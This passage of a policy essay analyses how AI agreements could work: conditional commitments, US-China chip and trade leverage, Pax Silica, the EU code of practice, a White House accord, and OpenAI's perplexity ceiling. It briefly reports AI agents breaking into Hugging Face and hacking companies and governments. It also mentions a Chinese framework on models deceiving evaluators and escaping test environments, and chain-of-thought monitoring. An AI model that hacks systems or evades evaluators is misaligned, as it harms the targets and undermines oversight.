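Sharing finished services, such as help with medical diagnosis, would be safer than sharing the means of building new models. Members can switch off access to a model that runs on their own computers as soon as a recipient breaks the rules, but they cannot easily recover chips they have delivered or the files that make up a trained model. A recipient could use either to develop more powerful AI. Expertise is just as hard to take back, and Trager and colleagues warn that less advanced states might use an international institution to discover technological secrets, as some are believed to have done through the nuclear agency.

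The recipient also has reason to worry, because the provider may stop sharing once it has what it wants. The research organisation Forethought discusses a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in exchange for continued access to its best models. If the United States developed superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies' chips and could then withdraw that access. Forethought suggests that allies could demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States did this, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project.

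It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to that, but the suggestion shows how difficult it would be to guarantee a benefit that one side controls when the balance of power may change completely. The exchange also doesn't limit AI development. Governments could add a limit, but without one the deal might speed up American development by securing the country's supply of chips.

### Whether governments would agree before a crisis

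Leicht doubts that governments will adopt any of these designs in time. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, apparently written in 2025, he argues that the political incentives for preventive agreements may never align. He considers conditional commitments, among other preventive measures, close to impossible.

The United States can already regulate its own developers, so it needs little from other countries on AI. Leicht thinks it might want concessions on other subjects, such as manufacturing, military bases or intelligence, which supports linking AI to separate negotiations. But he also thinks the United States is unwilling to make even fairly minor concessions to allies in return for their help. Verification would also require both leading powers to reveal something about their models and computing facilities that they would rather keep secret.

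Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's example is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. He thinks governments that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over their tier, but India and the EU hardly reacted. Governments' priorities may also change during negotiations. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation and almost failed when AI became politically important, because leaders reopened compromises officials had already reached.

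Leicht expects agreements to follow crises. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended an arms race only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He recommends preparing short, narrow proposals that leaders could adopt separately at an emergency summit.

The events of 2026 partly test Leicht's view. Trager describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models, and how other developers found that their own agents had hacked companies and governments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for treaties on AI safety, but Trager judges that governments largely ignored them. This fits Leicht's doubt that a wake-up call would be enough, though the incidents may have done too little damage to count as the kind of crisis he has in mind. His claim that middle powers care less about AI than the leading states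 do looks weaker now that so many middle-power leaders have endorsed the September call.

A conditional commitment could combine features of preventive and reactive agreements, because governments can sign it before a crisis and it takes effect only afterwards. For example, they could promise now to halt large training runs if an AI system causes a disaster of a specified size and the other signatories halt too. Suppose halting would mean a loss of 5 units. A sceptical government that puts the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 100 would expect to lose only 0.05 units by signing. A government that puts the chance at 1 in 2 would expect to lose 2.5, but would also expect to gain much more from preventing further harm. The disagreement that Leicht sees as an obstacle would therefore make the sceptic's signature easier to obtain, since a small reward might be enough to offset its expected loss.

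If the disaster happened, governments could dispute whether an AI system had caused it, and a state that had fallen behind might refuse to stop. Even so, they would be arguing over an agreed text, which is better than having to draft one overnight.

### How the designs fit the five structures

Most of these designs reserve benefits for members or penalise outsiders. Hardly any tie a limit on AI to a separate negotiation, although the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have proposed exchanging trade for slower AI development. Several designs appear more than once because they combine structures.

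| Structure | Design | How the link works |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-in | Chips for Peace, in part | Members accept regulation, benefit-sharing and export controls as connected commitments |
| Conditional commitment | Chips for frontier access, discussed by Forethought | Chip supply and access to models depend on each other, with no limit on AI |
| Conditional commitment, but on risk | Scholefield and colleagues | Development pauses if a model's risks are unacceptable, whatever other states do |
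| Entry-into-force threshold, in effect | Scher and colleagues | The agreement is viable only if both the United States and China take part |
| Benefit reserved for members | Trager and colleagues | Certified states can trade freely in AI goods and inputs |
| Benefit reserved for members | Scher and colleagues | Parties can use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes |
| Penalty for outsiders | Trager and colleagues; Trager | States that fail the standards lose trade in AI products and inputs |
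| Penalty for outsiders | Scher and colleagues | Outsiders lose access to chips, and members may disrupt prohibited projects |
| Penalty for outsiders, aimed at companies | LaForge and Orr | Developers that fail to meet testing and audit requirements lose access to the joint market |

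## How much leverage do chips and trade give over a state that stays out?

Most proposed AI agreements rely on withholding chips or market access from states that refuse limits. The United States can already do both to China. In 2026 the two governments discussed AI, tariffs and minerals at the same summits, but the United States obtained no limit on AI development and apparently didn't ask for one.

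### What the two governments agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

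According to the same fact sheet, the two sides agreed on lower tariffs for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) lists toys, holiday decorations and children's car seats among the Chinese goods. The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

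The incident channel was little more than an intention. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. It was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster (*US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need its own rules requiring leading AI developers to disclose serious incidents. The two governments could then agree how serious an incident had to be before one alerted the other.

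On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described the tariff cuts, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

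Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions, so China could later deny having promised anything specific.

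A firmer precedent is the November 2024 commitment in which Xi and President Biden publicly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not require either government to give up any AI models or chips. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the American foreign policy institute CFR, calls the commitment sensible but doubts that it is a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development.

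### Were the AI terms conditional on trade?

Neither government has said that the tariff cuts depend on the AI dialogue, or the dialogue on the tariff cuts. The published accounts of the September package describe no provision for suspending one if the other fails. The Board of Trade, which handles the tariff cuts, dates from the Beijing summit in May, before the leaders formally established the dialogue. The governments therefore seem to have announced the AI terms alongside the trade terms without linking them.

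An informal connection is still possible, because Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, handle both subjects. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, published in the newsletter Sinocism, would put the same two men in charge of a permanent AI dialogue to connect it to the wider economic relationship. But it would limit the talks to dangers that threaten both countries, and would not ask either to give up its technological ambitions.

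The United States and China have made conditional deals when they wanted to. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), in October 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, in exchange for China pausing new restrictions on rare earths. The two governments made no such deal on AI safety.

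The United States has also put trade ahead of a security concern. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to punish China for hacking American telephone networks, because officials feared that sanctions would endanger the trade deal. If AI limits were linked to trade, and the United States valued the trade deal more than the limits, China could likewise threaten to end the deal whenever the United States tried to enforce them.

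### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump told reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that it led China by at least a year and that he intended to keep the lead. In May, Bessent had called maintaining the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he was right, the American lead was enough to bring China into talks, but it has not yet produced an agreement.

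China has a different reason for refusing. The Brussels Times article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that Chinese models are closing the gap and that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A slowdown now would limit China just as those advantages began to matter.

American calls for restraint have reinforced this suspicion. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers "pace the frontier", but he also called for tighter chip controls and a lead for democracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an earlier conversation in Beijing, in which its American writer mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to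 coordinate on nuclear weapons. His Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

Chinese authorities recognise the danger. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes a national safety framework that covers models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments. The framework is only guidance, but it suggests China resists a slowdown mainly because it fears losing a race. If so, China would want assurance about what the United States will do, as well as a reward.

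Analysts disagree about China's aims. An essay from NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. The essay relies on analogies to interwar Germany and the Soviet Union, which are weak evidence of what China would do. By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". If China is not racing to superintelligence, it has less to lose from a limit, and a modest inducement might be enough. If it intends to cheat, no inducement would help without inspections.

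### Threatening to throttle

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib start from China's fear of falling behind. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

Whether a threat works depends on the terms of the deal offered with it, as an invented example shows. Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 5 units, an equal ceiling for both countries at 4, and permanent second place at 2. The United States then threatens to cut off supplies, which would lower the value of racing to 3. China would now prefer the equal ceiling to racing, but it would still race rather than accept permanent second place.

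| China's choice | Value if nothing is cut off | Value if racing triggers a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Race on | 5 | 3 |
| Accept permanent second place | 2 | 2 |
| Accept an equal ceiling | 4 | 4 |

The threat is enough to make China prefer a ceiling that is equal for both countries to racing, but not enough to make it accept second place. China would accept second place only if the United States reduced the value of racing by more than 3 units. alesziegler similarly expects China to accept an equal ceiling more readily than a subordinate position (*alesziegler's quick takes*, Effective Altruism Forum).

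A pacing deal could, however, slow both countries equally without capping them at the same level. By one estimate, Chinese AI models are about six months behind American ones. If both countries halved their speed, China would need a year to reach the current American level, and the United States would still be ahead by then. Equal pacing would therefore keep China in second place, which it fears. A fixed cap on capability would let China catch up, ending the lead that Trump wants to keep. The treaty-entry models produced the same conflict between the leader and the country behind.

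To use chip controls as a bargaining tool, Washington would also have to be willing to relax them in return for China accepting a ceiling. China gains no access to chips by accepting one if the United States will restrict them anyway, and Amodei's essay proposes chip controls alongside pacing. Many supporters of the controls would resist relaxing them.

The leverage also depends on what the United States threatens to cut off. Fewer chips would directly reduce what China can achieve by racing. A tariff on toys would hurt Chinese exporters and American shoppers but not China's AI laboratories, so it would have to do much more economic damage to change the government's decision. But a tariff cut is easier to reverse than a delivery of chips.

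ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American models and methods so closely. An American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. Limits on American computing power would still erase a good part of the American lead, and Chinese developers would be free to continue. But if the estimate is roughly right, the United States could begin to restrain itself without first forcing China to agree.

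### What the United States can withhold

The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese companies have partly made up for this gap by renting American chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026 and about a third of the capacity it could use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk describes these figures as illustrative, and in April it had estimated that renting supplied more than a third of China's total AI computing power. The historian Chris Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* also cites estimates of a fifth, and adds that the share could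 rise to a third in 2027 as new data centres open.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this supply. Its rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies the computing power of more than about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

ChinaTalk estimates that blocking each tenth of China's rented capacity would delay the growth of its most advanced computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. If the rule blocked half, the delay would be about six months. The quality of Chinese models would probably be set back less, since developers can still learn from American ones. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's main technology share index fell 13 percent over two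 weeks, which suggests that investors took the restriction seriously.

Rented chips are better suited to bargaining than sold ones because the provider can switch them off. The rule also leaves room for a bargain, since officials will judge each application individually and the rule states no criteria for approval. They could approve rentals to Chinese developers that submit their models to agreed safety tests. But the United States imposed the restriction without giving China a way to avoid it by accepting a limit.

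The licensed sale of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump approved in December 2025, was a similar missed opportunity. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, calculated that the H200 was about 30 percent more powerful than the best Chinese chip, and reported that Huawei didn't expect to match it until late 2027. He recommended selling the chips in limited numbers and using each shipment as leverage, but noted that Trump seemed to have gained nothing from China in exchange.

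The United States asked for money in return for allowing chip sales. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions as testing in the United States, a cap on exports at half of domestic sales, and a 25 percent tariff on each shipment. The government had taken 15 percent of the revenue from an earlier round of sales, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). Withholding chips means giving up this income and a market that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued at $50 billion a year.

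China then declined most of what the United States offered. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* cites reports that by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had arrived. Beijing had told its companies to pause their orders and use domestic chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) concludes that the United States got little for the concession and that China didn't want the chips.

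ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the US Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. China's government seems willing to let its companies use American chips abroad but wary of depending on them at home. An offer of finished chips would therefore appeal more to Chinese companies than to the government, which would have to sign any agreement.

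According to Tech Trenches, the Chinese government wanted looser export controls before the September summit and had separately sought relief from restrictions on the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Better memory would help China make its own chips, as would the advanced chip-making machines that the United States also restricts. Memory and machines would make a more persuasive offer than finished chips, but they would also reduce the American advantage that future bargains depend on. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* recommends banning sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, which would leave neither available to bargain with.

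### What China can withhold

China can retaliate with rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, missiles and drones. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on them, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Within weeks both had backed down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the tariff threat had given him "a great deal of leverage", according to CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says additional 100% tariffs on China*. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, by contrast, considers China's retaliation in that year's trade war effective and says Trump backed down.

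Both accounts are partly true, since each government suspended a measure that the other feared. But China conceded less than it appeared to. The New Republic's *Scott Bessent Reveals Trump’s Infuriating China Trade Plan* points out that Beijing delayed the new controls for a year and kept its earlier ones. In September 2026, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

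This makes it harder for the United States to use its advantages. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the main American difficulty as holding China back without provoking further rare-earth restrictions. As of September, the administration had avoided tougher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. The November rule shows that the risk of retaliation does not rule out new restrictions, although GZERO Media considers the rule calibrated to avoid antagonising Beijing too much.

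### How using leverage weakens it

Each side has pushed the other to find substitutes. After the October 2025 dispute, Bessent told the Financial Times that China had made a real mistake by threatening to cut off rare earths. Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ* reports that he expected China's advantage to last at most 12 to 24 months, because the United States would develop other suppliers. Eleven months later, American officials were still negotiating over shortages, so the 12-month estimate looks optimistic.

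American chip controls have had a comparable effect on China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" the country's drive for self-reliance. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that they bought time but argues that they also encouraged a separate Chinese technology industry. China would probably have built up its chipmakers without the controls, but more slowly. It is also far from self-reliant, since Chinese developers were still renting more than a million chips' worth of American computing power four years after the controls began.

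If China comes to depend less on foreign chips, an agreement that relies on access to them may not last. Suppose China loses 4 units of benefit a year by keeping a limit, and would lose 6 if it were cut off from foreign chips. It has good reason to keep the limit. If Chinese factories improve until the cut-off would mean losing only 3, China would do better to abandon the limit and accept the cut-off. By then, the agreement would need another inducement, or enough mutual trust to survive without one. Waiting to negotiate would not preserve this leverage if China's chipmakers keep improving in the meantime.

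Smuggling weakens the controls faster. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation in the United States, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire calls Southeast Asia a massive hub for chip smuggling. In response, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also closes a route that let Chinese designers get advanced chips made abroad without a licence.

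The rule leaves new gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company that loses access in Malaysia might rent computing power in Virginia instead. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a user. The operator of the two largest Malaysian sites in ChinaTalk's analysis gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of the capacity at those sites could fall outside the rule.

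Enforcement also depends on political support that may not last. Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. ChinaTalk's *Jensen Returns* reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist the same day, but that former officials feared the president had promised Nvidia lenient treatment. China has less reason to make concessions in exchange for relief from a restriction it doesn't expect Washington to enforce.

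### Could Pax Silica acquire a safety condition?

The United States has also organised other states around the AI supply chain. In December 2025 it founded Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence to coerce them. On 15 November 2026, the day before the chip rule, the six founders signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

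The declaration commits its signatories to protect both sensitive technology (including chips, software and knowledge) and infrastructure such as ports, power systems and data networks. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, the signatories also plan five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The announcement mentions no duty to test AI models or limit their training.

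The declaration does not name China, but Tseng notes in the Epoch Times that it refers to keeping technology from "hostile actors". Asked about it the next day, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". China has its own alternative to promote, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026. If that body offered useful technology without conditions, states that disliked Pax Silica's terms could turn to it instead.

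In theory, the group could support a safety condition. Its members supply materials, memory and chips that AI developers need, and the Netherlands would add the most advanced chip-making machines. At least three signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also backed the September call for international control of frontier models. The working group on security could start with protecting models from theft, then move on to incident reports and testing.

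Members also get faster customs clearance for trusted shipments of AI equipment, a benefit they could reserve for states that meet a safety standard. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the group, announced the system, called PaxPass, at a summit in June. But NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* also quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Many governments at that summit were due to sign a declaration in favour of AI growth. States that joined on those terms might refuse a limit added later, and the United States, whose president rejects such limits, is unlikely to propose one.

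Faster customs checks would be a small reward. Exemption from the new chip licences would be worth far more, but membership does not bring it. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the November declaration, yet it is one of the five countries whose chip imports now need a licence. If the United States exempted members that tracked their chips and required safety tests from the developers using them, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would have a reason to accept the same rules. This would resemble certifying countries, and it would require less of the United States than a cap on training.

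A safety condition on access to chips would do little to restrain China unless China could qualify too. The group's members would have to offer chips or rented computing power to Chinese developers that accepted the same tests and monitoring, which would also address part of China's complaint about exclusive groupings. That offer would be hard to reconcile with the group's main purpose of keeping sensitive technology away from rivals. For now, a safety condition could raise standards in countries that want American chips, but China has no comparable reason to accept one.

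## Can a link bring in companies that refuse?

China can refuse a limit on AI because no other state can make laws for it. But a government can bind every company that sells in its territory, whether or not the company agrees.

Companies also resist by lobbying before a law passes, and they can ask their home governments to object to a foreign one, as several governments did over the EU's charge on airlines. They can move their training abroad, although this achieves little if the law covers everything sold in the market. They can also withhold products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU because it found the rules there unpredictable.

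### The EU's code and the law behind it

The EU has a voluntary track and a binding one for the same companies. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. These providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

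The voluntary track is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act.

A company that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has formal technical standards, though signing alone does not prove compliance. According to its guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

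A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps. It may also receive more requests for information. It therefore takes on extra work and the risk that the Commission will reject its approach. Whether or not a company signs, the maximum fine is 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, 3 percent would be almost $5 billion.

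Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach, so it has to demonstrate compliance on copyright and transparency in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code.

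It is too early to judge the code by its penalties. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The four months since then are a short time for a case that ends in a fine, because the Commission must first give the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

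The binding track nevertheless seems to give the voluntary one most of its force. The large developers signed the code a year before the Commission could fine anyone, presumably because they expected to need a way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the law, which is a much better result than climate negotiators got when Canada left Kyoto. However, some signatories had already published their own safety frameworks, so the safety chapter may have required little extra work from them, and they might have signed something similar even without a law.

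The law also partly depends on the code. The Act states its duties briefly, and without the code the Commission would have had no agreed account of an adequate safety assessment. If every large developer had refused to cooperate, the Commission could have written common rules itself under the Act. A boycott therefore could not have prevented regulation, and companies could gain by helping to shape the code.

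This arrangement works for testing and documentation. It would be harder to apply to a limit on AI development, because the Act does not limit what a model can do. The Act also excludes military uses and most research on models before they reach the market, so a company could keep its most capable model in its own laboratories and use it to build the next one.

### An American accord with nothing behind it

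The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not backed by a binding negotiating track. It is a one-page document that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

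Each company committed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the process. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

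Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least for now, its own testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

Companies that stay out appear to face no consequences. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and the other accounts describe no penalty for them and no benefit reserved for signatories. The government could create such a benefit, for instance by buying AI services only from companies that submit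 to an outside audit.

| Company | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |

Meta and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord after rejecting all or part of the EU's voluntary code. The two texts are not exactly comparable, because the EU code covers more subjects, including copyright. But the accord gives regulators no standard for judging signatories, which probably made it easier to sign. Companies do not always prefer the weaker text, since Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code but not the accord. They may have had little reason to sign an accord that offered them nothing.

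### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have also made, or tried to make, promises to one another. Free-riding threatens these promises too. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them".

Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

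A promise to pause is much weaker if it depends on having a lead than if it depends on others pausing too. Suppose three developers have models within a month of one another. If each promises to pause only when it is well ahead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous the models become. All three can stop together if each promises instead to pause when the other two do. A promise based on a lead is useful when one company is far in front, but the pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race.

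In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. In the first, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's next promise was to take this step whatever its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

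OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic has kept at least part of that commitment. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have had this kind of access since mid-October.

Altman's response is some evidence that one company can bring another along without a formal link. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks this happens. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The benefit at stake is skilled staff, whom a careless developer could lose to a careful one.

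This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and it concerns practices that are fairly easy to adopt. Six evaluators do not slow a company down much. A developer that expected to win the race by skipping a safety measure might accept losing a few recruits over it.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common ceiling

OpenAI has proposed something more demanding: shared standards, so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes this as "a real competitive cost" and says the company had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

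On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested what the standard might measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is then

−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ),

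where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76, it is choosing between about 2.1.

OpenAI also published its own scores, measured on its internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model scoring about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

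Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a limit together, so no company would have to hold back alone. They would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. For instance, developers might agree not to train a model that scores below 0.70 until they had such a tool.

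The milestone gives companies a reason to invest in safety research, since whoever reaches it releases everybody from the limit. It also gives them a reason to declare success too early, so an independent body would need to judge whether a new monitoring tool works. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle who would verify the milestone or how. Business Standard adds that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date.

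Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other's into 250, the first model has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and they probably couldn't use OpenAI's private code.

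A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training models to reason, which happens after pretraining. A ceiling just below GPT-4's score would have done little to stop that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, so he would combine perplexity with other measurements.

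A cap on perplexity has an advantage over the limits on computation in most draft treaties, because it would also cover gains from better training methods. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped that other companies would publish their scores.

By the end of November, no other developer had publicly accepted the ceiling. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Anthropic would rather use tests of what models can do but has not named a specific test. The two companies want a common limit but have no agreed way to tell when a developer has reached it. The EU's conditional offer of a 30 percent emissions cut had a similar defect.

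### From company promises to law

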